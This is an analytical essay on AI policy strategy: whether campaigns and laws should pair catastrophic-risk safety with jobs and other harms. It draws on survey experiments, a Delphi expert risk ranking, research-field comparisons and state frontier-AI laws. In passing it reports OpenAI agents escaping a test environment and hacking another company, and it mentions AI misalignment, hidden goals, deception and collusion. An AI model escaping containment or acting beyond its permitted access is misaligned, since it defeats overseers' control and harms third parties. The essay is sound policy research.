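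A more serious problem is the lack of a route to a global ban. Unrest might win a ban in only one region, and countries without one could expect faster growth. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that unions would coordinate internationally, but Cappelen and colleagues observe that unhappy American workers have little influence over Chinese policy. Sanders's data center bill might put pressure on other countries, since it would prohibit exports of AI computing hardware to those without comparable laws. Its effect would depend on how much those countries needed American hardware, and those able to make their own might do that instead of passing such laws.

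Fast automation could strengthen support for a ban, but it would also embed AI in the economy sooner, making the ban harder to carry out. Cappelen and colleagues do not know which effect is larger. A ban only on new research would avoid some of this difficulty, because organisations could keep the systems they already had, but it would do less for the workers whose anger led to it.

So far, an accident may have done more than unemployment to prompt a proposed ban on superintelligence. Phillips reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban shortly after news that OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The timing doesn't prove that the incident caused the proposal, and Sanders had already met Yudkowsky and Soares in February.

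### The unions' own interests

American unions are a difficult base for either strategy. In April 2026 the president of the AFL-CIO, Liz Shuler, called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous" at an event with Sanders, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). But Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, finds the movement divided. Spending on data center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential building. Electricians and plumbers depend on this work, and their unions have fought moratoriums. A coalition of 14 construction unions has partnered with OpenAI. The American Federation of Teachers trains teachers to use AI with money or help from AI companies. Its president does not support a national moratorium on data centers, but the president of a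 union of office employees has called on labor to unite against data centers.

This is not a fair test of Sterri and Skjelbred's prediction, because the rapid mass unemployment they describe has not happened. But it does cast doubt on the idea of a single shock that all workers share, since AI may eliminate an accountant's job while giving an electrician overtime.

What a campaign demands may therefore matter more than how many demands it makes. A halt to data center construction takes work from electricians immediately, while a ban on superintelligence might leave many data centers running existing models. In Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), Ginny Hogan suggests that construction unions could use their position to press AI companies on safety, job protection and the distribution of profits.

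### From a coalition to a bill

The number of demands a coalition makes does not determine how many issues a law covers. A broad coalition can ask for a separate bill for each demand, and a single-issue campaign may have to accept a package because legislators insist on it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about what allies must agree on before they will work together. But legislators often vote for parts of a bill they dislike to get the parts they want, so an extra clause can win votes as well as lose them.

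Sanders's data center bill would guarantee union jobs at any center built after the moratorium, but construction unions oppose moratoriums anyway. The future jobs would have to make up for the loss of current ones. Unlike the parts of an ordinary package, the bill's many parts are conditions for ending the pause. Someone who mainly wanted a long pause might welcome each condition, since Congress would have to meet them all. But a dispute about electricity bills could then keep construction frozen after the safety problem had been solved. The conditions could also weaken the pause if they led a later Congress to repeal the whole law.

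*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presented the bill as a pause to ensure the safety of humanity. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described its purpose as protecting workers, consumers and the environment, and called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. The bill's breadth may not be the reason, since a plain moratorium would have faced much of the same opposition. The bill that Sanders and Casar planned in September is narrower. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced research until the country has a strict safety regime, and push for treaties. It has no provisions on wages or electricity, though it may place heavier demands on AI companies than the first bill did.

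## Survey experiments on attention, persuasion and policy packages

A campaign about extinction might hurt people who want rules on layoffs or biased software, even if the campaigners also support those rules, because the public can attend to only so many problems and extinction is a dramatic one. In *AI and the Falling Sky* (2024), the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her co-authors compared alarm about existential risk to Chicken Little's belief that the sky is falling. They warned that this alarm pushes other ethical problems aside and cautioned against considering existential risk in isolation, which is an integrationist position, at least about ethics.

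The philosopher Torben Swoboda and his co-authors call this the Distraction Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Critics had made it mostly in the popular press, so the paper sets out to reconstruct it carefully.

The argument is that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms, which deserve it more. The first part is a factual claim, and it doesn't follow from the fact that attention is limited, because someone who spends ten minutes reading about extinction might otherwise have read about football. An alarming article might even get them interested in AI generally. The second part is a judgement about priorities. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone will probably disagree with it, and the argument gives them no reason to think the chance is lower.

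If the argument is right, it counts more against a separate public campaign on extinction than against a separate law. A technical law that few voters hear about takes little of their attention, though it does take legislators' time.

### Extinction headlines and worry about present harms

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the factual claim with three online survey experiments involving 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered all three, recording their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

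The headlines about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction uses it up. But survey participants can say they are very worried about everything. If they had to divide $100 between preventing engineered pandemics and helping people wrongly rejected by hiring software, giving more to one would mean giving less to the other.

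The experiments also asked every participant about immediate harms, and so brought those harms to mind. In ordinary life, a newspaper that prints a story about extinction may drop one about hiring software, and no survey question will remind its readers of the missing story. If extinction risk does distract from immediate harms, it may do so mainly among editors, legislators and charitable foundations, who have limited pages, committee hours and budgets, and a survey of the public would not detect it.

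*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder new to AI safety, cites Hoes and Gilardi's finding as encouraging for a strategy of starting with harms close to home and moving on to larger ones later. That strategy depends on concern about the first harms leading to concern about the larger ones, but Hoes and Gilardi found something weaker, that one concern does not crowd out the other.

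### Picking the best and worst of eighteen messages

Talk of extinction may do little to advance efforts to prevent it, even if it does not harm other causes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to build public pressure for regulation, so they had a practical interest in the answer.

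The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people using maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. A typical respondent therefore saw each message three or four times, alongside different messages.

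The simplest way to score such a test is to take the share of a message's appearances in which people picked it as best and subtract the share in which they picked it as worst. A message picked as best 30% of the time and worst 10% of the time would score 0.2. A score of zero can mean that nobody felt strongly about the message or that it divided people evenly.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well. Inequality and mental health scored poorly, although one unusual message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the mental health score. Existential risk scored lowest. According to the abstract, it was the weakest theme "across all demographics",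 but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Forced choices like these are good at separating messages that people would otherwise rate almost equally, but they measure only relative strength. They would produce a ranking of the 18 messages whether all of them or none of them would persuade someone to sign a petition. The test also had no control group that saw no messages, and it relied on people to judge what would persuade them.

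Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor result: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They acknowledge that they borrowed these ideas from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI. The moderate score for weapons of mass destruction fits poorly with the first and third explanations, because an engineered plague is deadly and very few people have experienced one. The researchers suspect that global tensions had raised that score.

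Someone campaigning for a catastrophic-risk law such as SB 53 could talk about terrorists and pathogens without mentioning extinction. In the survey, that message appealed mostly to the oldest respondents and to Trump voters. The inequality theme did best with those aged 25 to 34. A campaign that combined both themes might reach more people than a campaign using only one, if neither group minded the other's message.

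The tone of a message about extinction also affects how great people think the danger is. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment that compared a frightening article about existential risk with a hopeful one and a mixed one. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger most, and the hopeful one least. Readers found the frightening article less credible, which offset part of its effect. These results concern perceived danger, and someone who believes in a danger may still do nothing about it.

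### What a score of 14 out of 100 means

According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults and reported it in March 2026. The trial measured how willing people were to act on different AI harms after reading about them.

| Harm | Willingness to act |
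|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score is exactly 100, so the index is probably relative to the most effective harm. The 14 in the last row can't mean that 14% of people would act to prevent extinction, since the environment's score of 100 would then mean that everyone would act on the environment. The post does not explain the calculation, and two natural methods have very different implications.

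Suppose 40% of people who read about environmental damage were willing to act. If the index compares total willingness, a score of 14 for extinction would mean that only 5.6% of those who read about extinction were willing (0.14 × 40). But the index might instead compare increases over a group that read about no harm. If 30% of that group were willing to act, reading about environmental damage added 10 points and reading about extinction added 1.4, so 31.4% of those who read about extinction were willing. The low score could therefore mean either that few people who read about extinction were willing to act, or that reading about it barely changed how many were.

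The post also reports that over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. Signing a petition is stronger evidence of support than stating an intention to, but the figure covers all participants, so it does not show whether those who had read about extinction signed less often than the others.

Social Change Lab appears to have described its plans for this research in a Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The proposal was to randomly assign people to eight groups and measure both their intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. If the British trial kept eight equal groups, each had about 430 people. With roughly a quarter of people signing, a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The trial could therefore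 detect only a large difference in signatures between the environment and extinction groups.

The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) report a different finding from Social Change Lab, that people were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare. This may come from another study or from a different question in the same one. The results are compatible, since people can worry most about warfare and still be more willing to act against a data center that might raise their electricity bills. According to the post, anger was the only emotion in the trial that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and on behalf of others for whom they felt responsible.

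### Jobs in America, the environment in Britain

Extinction was the weakest theme in both the American and British tests, but the results for jobs differed somewhat. Jobs came first in the American test and scored 58 in the British one, well behind the environment. This difference may be due more to the themes tested than to the countries. The American test had no environmental theme, and the British one, according to the post, did not cover children and AI companions.

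The methods also differ. The Americans chose between messages, whereas the British trial randomly assigned people something to read and measured their willingness to act. Trippenbach and colleagues found a hint of the difference between preferring a message and acting on it. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. So a message about jobs could be the most popular and still persuade few people to attend a meeting.

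Surveys of general concern are even less settled. Trippenbach and colleagues write that worry about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% across various polls. Their sources include a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, which employs two of them. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the same foundation for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Pollsters may have worded their questions differently, but campaigners should be careful about basing a strategy on either trend.

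These results support the organisers who want to reach people through "side roads" such as jobs and schools. They are much less useful for deciding what a coalition should demand. Both tests varied the reason for acting on AI, but neither measured whether people would accept a ban on superintelligence only if it came with a tax on AI profits, which would require varying the policies themselves.

### How a conjoint experiment works

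Researchers usually study policy packages with a conjoint experiment. Each respondent chooses between two packages shown side by side, then repeats the task with new pairs. A computer sets each feature at random. For example, one package might require twelve weeks of safety testing for frontier models, create a fund for displaced workers and include no rule on deepfakes. The other might require four weeks of testing, create no fund and make sexual deepfakes a crime.

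After thousands of choices, the researchers compare all the packages that included the fund with all those that did not. Because the computer assigned features at random, the two sets are alike on average in everything else. The effect of the fund is then

effect = (share chosen with the fund) − (share chosen without it).

If people chose 56% of the packages with the fund and 44% of those without it, the effect is 12 percentage points. Researchers call this the average marginal component effect, because it averages the effect of one component over every combination of the others. The method lets them test many features at once, and respondents may find it easier to choose between two concrete laws than to explain how much they value each part.

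Someone who dislikes both packages must still pick one, just as voters do in some elections, so the 56% does not mean that a majority supports those packages. Researchers have to ask separately whether people would prefer a package to no new law.

The average can also hide how a policy's effect depends on the rest of the package. A workers' fund might increase support for a weak safety law but not for a strict one. Anyone deciding whether to combine the two subjects needs to know the fund's effect among packages that contain the safety rule they want.

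### Climate policy with a minimum wage

The political scientists Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes tested packages of this sort in a conjoint experiment in *Combining Climate, Economic, and Social Policy Builds Public Support for Climate Action in the US* (2020). Some American politicians had proposed a Green New Deal, which would combine emissions cuts with economic and social reforms. Critics thought these reforms would drive away people who wanted only a climate policy.

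In the experiment, adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee increased support for climate packages, especially among people of colour. This is evidence against the assumption that every extra demand shrinks a coalition. Respondents could put up with parts they disliked to get parts they wanted, unlike the imaginary coalition members who had to accept all ten demands.

A package that includes a higher minimum wage will attract people who want a higher minimum wage, so the result does not show that the additions made people think better of climate policy itself. This extra support may be enough for a campaigner who only needs the bill to pass. But combining the climate measure and the minimum wage gained nothing if a legislature would have passed them separately.

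Average public support can also mislead a campaigner who needs votes from both parties. Suppose a country has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and a survey finds the following support for an AI law (the numbers are invented).

| | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing alone | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Safety testing with a workers' fund | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The fund raises overall support by five points, but it could make a bill harder to pass in the United States Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate and one party seldom has that many. A Republican senator whose voters are evenly divided on testing alone might support it, but would find the package harder to support. Democrats who firmly controlled a state legislature could pass the package without Republican votes.

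### No equivalent test for AI

No experiment seems to have done the same for AI by randomly adding help for workers or rules on deepfakes to a law on catastrophic risk. The climate result is therefore the closest evidence, but it may not apply well to AI.

Climate policy often raises prices that households pay directly, so a job guarantee or cheaper housing can compensate them. The cost of testing a frontier model falls first on a few very large companies. Most voters would not notice it or need compensation, though electricians who build data centers might need it if the law slowed construction.

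There may also be less support left to gain. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. With support already that high, adding a workers' fund could not raise it by 30 points. Support for a particular law would probably be lower, because "rules for AI safety" is such a broad phrase. Still, a lack of public agreement does not look like the main obstacle.

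Wiblin (2026) describes a different obstacle in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast and want companies to develop it more carefully, but the issue is not yet extremely important to them. If Wiblin is right, a workers' fund that raised support for a safety law by only a point or two might still help the law by making some people care a great deal about the outcome. An ordinary conjoint experiment would miss this benefit because it gives the same weight to someone who barely prefers a package as to someone who would vote against their own party to get it.

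A useful experiment on AI would therefore offer people the safety rule alone, the safety rule in a package with help for workers, and both as separate bills. Researchers would also ask how much each law would affect people's vote, and report the results by party. The separate bills are important because, if people supported them as strongly as the package, a campaigner could get the benefits of a broad coalition without making the safety rule depend on whether the workers' fund passes.

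### From a signature to a safety rule

People who agree with a message may still not act on it. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 participants, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade people in conversation. They measured changes in attitudes and in actions, including signing petitions, and found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and actions were correlated. The experiments tested persuasion by AI rather than messages about its dangers, so they offer campaigners only indirect evidence. Still, they are a good reason to distrust message tests that measure only opinions, and to give more weight to real signatures.

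*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The post treats the contrast as the trial's result appearing in real behaviour. But signing a petition takes far less effort than going to a march, and the townspeople were opposing one building that their local officials could refuse. It would be fairer to ask the same people to sign petitions on both issues and compare the results.

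People who do act may not ask for anything that reduces catastrophic risk. A bookkeeper who fears losing her job to AI might want retraining, longer notice of layoffs or a limit on automated dismissals. A legislature could give her all of these without requiring anyone to check whether a new model can help design a pathogen. This is a version of Leicht's worry about popular movements, and signatures on a petition for "AI regulation" cannot show whether it is justified.

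Trippenbach and colleagues think the gap can be bridged. They argue that anger about young people who killed themselves after talking to chatbots could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors could later use the same powers and skills to deal with catastrophic risk. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. But they concede that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, and that the wider benefit depends on campaigners deliberately working for it.

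On this argument, children may be a better starting point than jobs, even though jobs scored higher. A parent who wants to know that a chatbot is safe before a child uses it is already asking for a test before release. Tests for child safety and catastrophic risk would look for different things, since a model that never encourages self-harm might still explain how to culture a virus, but the legal duty to test would be similar. Job loss leads less naturally to testing because a model can put people out of work by doing what its developer intended.

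Respondents in these studies also met no organised opposition, whereas companies would respond in a real campaign. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* mentions a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI. A jobs message might be particularly easy to use against regulation, because a company can tell the same worried workers that strict rules will send their jobs to China. Trippenbach and colleagues expect opponents to describe concern about everyday harms as a moral panic.

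Campaigners also lobby legislators, who may react differently from the public. The post credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with using extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. It concludes that extinction is a poor message for mass campaigning but useful in parliament. That is plausible, but this was not an experiment, so nobody knows how many parliamentarians would have agreed if the team had talked about jobs instead.

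## How experts rank the risks and how researchers divide them

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and reading the reasons clears up disagreements caused only by misunderstanding a question. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

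### Twenty-four risks on one scale

The 24 categories came from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts rated only the categories they knew about, an average of about eight each.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. An expert who gave 20 points to catastrophic, 30 to severe, 30 to substantial and 20 to minor would be giving the risk an average score of 3.5, about the same as the highest-ranked risks in the study.

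The experts did this for two scenarios. In one, companies and governments carried on as usual. In the other, they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
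| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Weapons and cyberattacks are harms that people cause deliberately with AI. Dangerous capabilities are skills, such as deception and weapons design, that can lead to harm through misuse, an accident or the AI system's own aims. An AI system that helped someone make a pathogen could belong in both categories. Misalignment means that a system acts against human goals or values.

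The five categories with the highest average severity were false information, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and power centralization. Their averages ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49, so their order means little. Everyday misuse, such as scams and sexual deepfakes, was a separate category and was not in the top five.

Experts gave inequality and unemployment, as a single category, an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts, almost the same as weapons. This supports integrationism less strongly than it seems to, because the $100 billion threshold is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, and mass unemployment could easily cost that much without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different kinds of harm. For example, an expert on jobs may have been thinking of lost income, and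 an expert on weapons of a million deaths. The categories also overlap, since the definition of power centralization includes growing inequality.

### How much the experts agreed

The experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, particularly for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no historical record. Some thought any misalignment failure could quickly become catastrophic, while others doubted that AI systems have goals at all. They agreed more about who would suffer. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and most chose the median itself. The experts met this standard on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

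The researchers also asked each expert to name up to three risks that worried them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% named, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, 12.5% would have named each one. So experts favour some risks over others, but nearly three quarters did not name even the most common choice.

The experts' probabilities may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. These experts also rated risks in their own specialities, and in earlier research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though these estimates are for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. But the experts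 answered before OpenAI agents hacked another company, and some might give higher probabilities now.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining the probabilities of different risks, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, one cyberattack using a stolen model could count under several headings. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Together, these would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030 (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but only if the risks were independent.

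### From a ranking to a law

The Delphi study's best support for joint governance comes from its questions about responsibility. For nearly all 24 risks, the experts considered developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible, along with governments and regulators. Some measures developers can take also reduce several risks at once. Better protection against theft, for example, keeps a model away from both scammers and terrorists. A government might therefore want one agency to inspect these measures.

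This reasoning is harder to apply to jobs. Saeri and colleagues attribute the persistence of inequality and power centralization largely to market structure, which a developer's safety team cannot change. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that such problems may need competition policy and labour protections as well as technical measures. A legislature could enact these in a single law or in three separate ones.

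A ranking also treats each risk by itself. With pragmatic efforts, competitive dynamics fall to 7%, below inequality and unemployment. Yet Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's article *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. The experts did not estimate such connections, for instance whether unrest over lost jobs would weaken safety rules, but the case for designing laws together depends on them.

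The experts also didn't say which measures would work. Suppose $1 billion could cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by weapons from 12% to 6%, but the chance of one caused by unemployment only from 11% to 10.9%. The two risks would rank almost level, but a government would do far more to prevent a catastrophe by spending the money on the weapons risk. The researchers deliberately left "pragmatic efforts" vague, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

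### Two collections of papers

Much of the research on these risks comes from two fields, AI safety and AI ethics, which compete for funding and attention. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,550 papers from the two fields. The 1,770 ethics papers came from that field's two largest conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so 383 of the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier review and the other 1,397 from 35 organisations and some individual researchers.

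The two researchers listed specific risks, 60 for ethics and 56 for safety, and made similar lists of remedies. One of them then read every title and abstract, in random order, and gave each paper up to three labels. The first set of labels came only from the paper's own field, while the second could come from either field. An ethics label on a safety paper, for example, counted as overlap.

Ethics papers were mostly about discrimination and exclusion. Safety papers most often dealt with badly specified systems, and their most common remedies made models more robust. Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics researchers studied algorithms that manage workers and automated decisions that people cannot challenge, while safety researchers studied AI systems that improve themselves or collude with one another.

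The fields overlapped on seven kinds of risk, including opaque models, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call such shared challenges "bridging problems" and recommend that the two fields work on them together. For example, safety researchers want to understand opaque models to stop them from failing, while ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable when the models fail. Both already use autoencoders, a tool for finding patterns inside a model. Safety researchers use them to identify the concepts a model uses, and ethics researchers use them to detect bias.

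Their proposal does not require the fields to merge or share a philosophy. They prefer it to open hostility, to avoiding the argument, and to what they call compartmentalized coexistence, in which researchers attend the same conferences but never discuss how their subjects interact. Like integrationists who object to separate agencies, they worry that this separation leads people to overlook problems on the boundary between the fields. They admit that the fields may sometimes recommend incompatible measures, and that confrontation may be better than a compromise that lets companies merely look responsible.

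The safety and ethics literatures have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper. This may reflect a real change of interests, or researchers may now be using the same AI tools to write. The choice of sources also affects how separate the fields look. FAccT, for example, is a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, so it is likely to have a large share of papers on discrimination.

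AI safety and AI ethics researchers can study the same topic, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), for years without working together or even meeting. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) therefore maps 4,564 safety and ethics researchers by who has written papers with whom, and treats citations as a less reliable sign of engagement.

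The division between safety and ethics also differs from the division between catastrophe and jobs. Ethics papers examine AI's current effects on work in more detail, but safety papers discuss what might happen to society after AI can do nearly everything people can. Economists do much of the research on job loss, and neither collection covers their journals.

### Forecasts, causes and values

More evidence would do little to bring the two camps together if they wanted different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, including some the guest left unstated. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, which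 did not depend on any other disagreement.

About two thirds of the root disagreements over extinction and 86% of those over jobs were about forecasts or causal claims. Only 11% and 7% were about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared, which is a causal question. They also disagree on a question of values, which is whether people hurt by a change that is good on average should get urgent help.

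These results suggest that one forecasting office could serve both a safety agency and a labour ministry, since both need to know how fast AI will improve and whether earlier technologies are a good guide. But Koçak and colleagues compared optimists and pessimists on the same topic, not people who put extinction first with people who put jobs first. Two people with identical forecasts could still disagree about how to divide spending between a small chance of extinction and certain layoffs. Guests also left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the results depend on how accurately the language models inferred them.

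### Should AI safety cover every harm?

Some critics of the division say that choosing between present and future harms is a false choice. Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argued in *Resolving the Battle of Short- vs. Long-Term AI Risks* (2023) that AI poses both kinds of risk, and that people should distinguish assessing a particular risk from the politics of risk. They warned that society might otherwise manage neither kind.

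The Delphi results are another reason to doubt the labels "short-term" and "long-term". The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%, while the full automation of work might take much longer. Timing is therefore a weak reason to have separate laws for catastrophe and jobs.

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini went further in *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025). They argued that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, including bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and that people should judge each project on its merits. Under this definition, a foundation with a fund for AI safety would have to consider a proposal on biased hiring software. Under a narrower one, it could reject the proposal without reading it.

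Even this definition may not cover job loss. If an employer replaces a bookkeeper with an AI system that works perfectly, it is debatable whether the system or the employer caused the harm.

The case for separate fields is that they need different skills. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers often involve affected people in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning of AI models for signs of trouble, a method absent from the ethics papers. Someone good at this monitoring may not know how to interview warehouse workers about a scheduling program, and learning to do both well could take years. A shared budget might also go mostly to whichever field had more people on the committee.

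But a broad field can have specialists. Medicine covers every disease, but heart surgeons don't treat depression. Some of the missing methods may also be ones the fields should adopt. For example, safety researchers who want AI systems to follow human values could learn from colleagues who regularly ask people what they value.

### Researchers and regulators

Laws do not have to follow the boundaries between research fields. Fire scientists, structural engineers and plumbing experts seldom write papers together, but one building code can use all their work because a building has to be safe in every respect. Conversely, tax inspectors and drug regulators both rely on statistical sampling, but that is no reason to merge them.

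Tools for looking inside AI models could likewise help one office check whether a model has a hidden goal and another check whether hiring software penalizes women. The offices could share a laboratory, but they would need different powers and procedures, because the first would decide whether a developer may release a model and the second whether an employer owes someone compensation.

Legislators have more reason to consider two subjects together when the rules on them conflict. A privacy law might require a company to delete users' conversations immediately, while a law on catastrophic risk requires it to search them for attempts to make a pathogen. Someone would have to decide which duty came first, even if privacy and biosecurity researchers had never read each other's work.

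## Laws confined to catastrophic risk

Most American states that have legislated on catastrophic AI risk have done so in separate statutes. California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills on the same model in Michigan and Massachusetts.

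### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as SB 53 |
| Companies covered | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Much the same as SB 53 |
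| Main duties | Take reasonable care, be able to shut models down, hire outside auditors every year, report incidents within 72 hours | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
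| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

None of these laws has rules on layoffs, wages, hiring software or sexual deepfakes. They cover fraud only at an enormous scale. Under SB 53, theft by an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight can count as a catastrophe if a single incident does more than $1 billion in damage. A million voice-cloning scams that took $2,000 each would do $2 billion in damage, but would probably count as separate incidents and fall outside the law.

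SB 1047 covered roughly the same dangers as SB 53 but would have required much more of developers. If a company spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model and then broke the law in a way that hurt people, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It also leaves the content of a safety framework largely to the company. According to a California Assembly analysis, developers must say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but they don't have to meet any particular standard.

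### Public computers and protected employees

CalCompute, one of two parts of SB 53 with only a loose connection to catastrophe, is a plan for a publicly owned computing cluster. It is meant to give computing power to researchers and others who can't afford a data centre, which is a small response to inequality. Three of the 14 seats on the body that designs the cluster go to labour organisations whose members are affected by AI. Brookings describes the plan as a way of showing that safety and innovation support each other.

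SB 53 also adds whistleblower protection to the state's Labor Code, barring employers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger. Although this is a workplace right, it suits a narrow law because its purpose is to get information about dangerous models out of the companies that build them. It covers few people, since it applies mainly to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem by accident might not be protected. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

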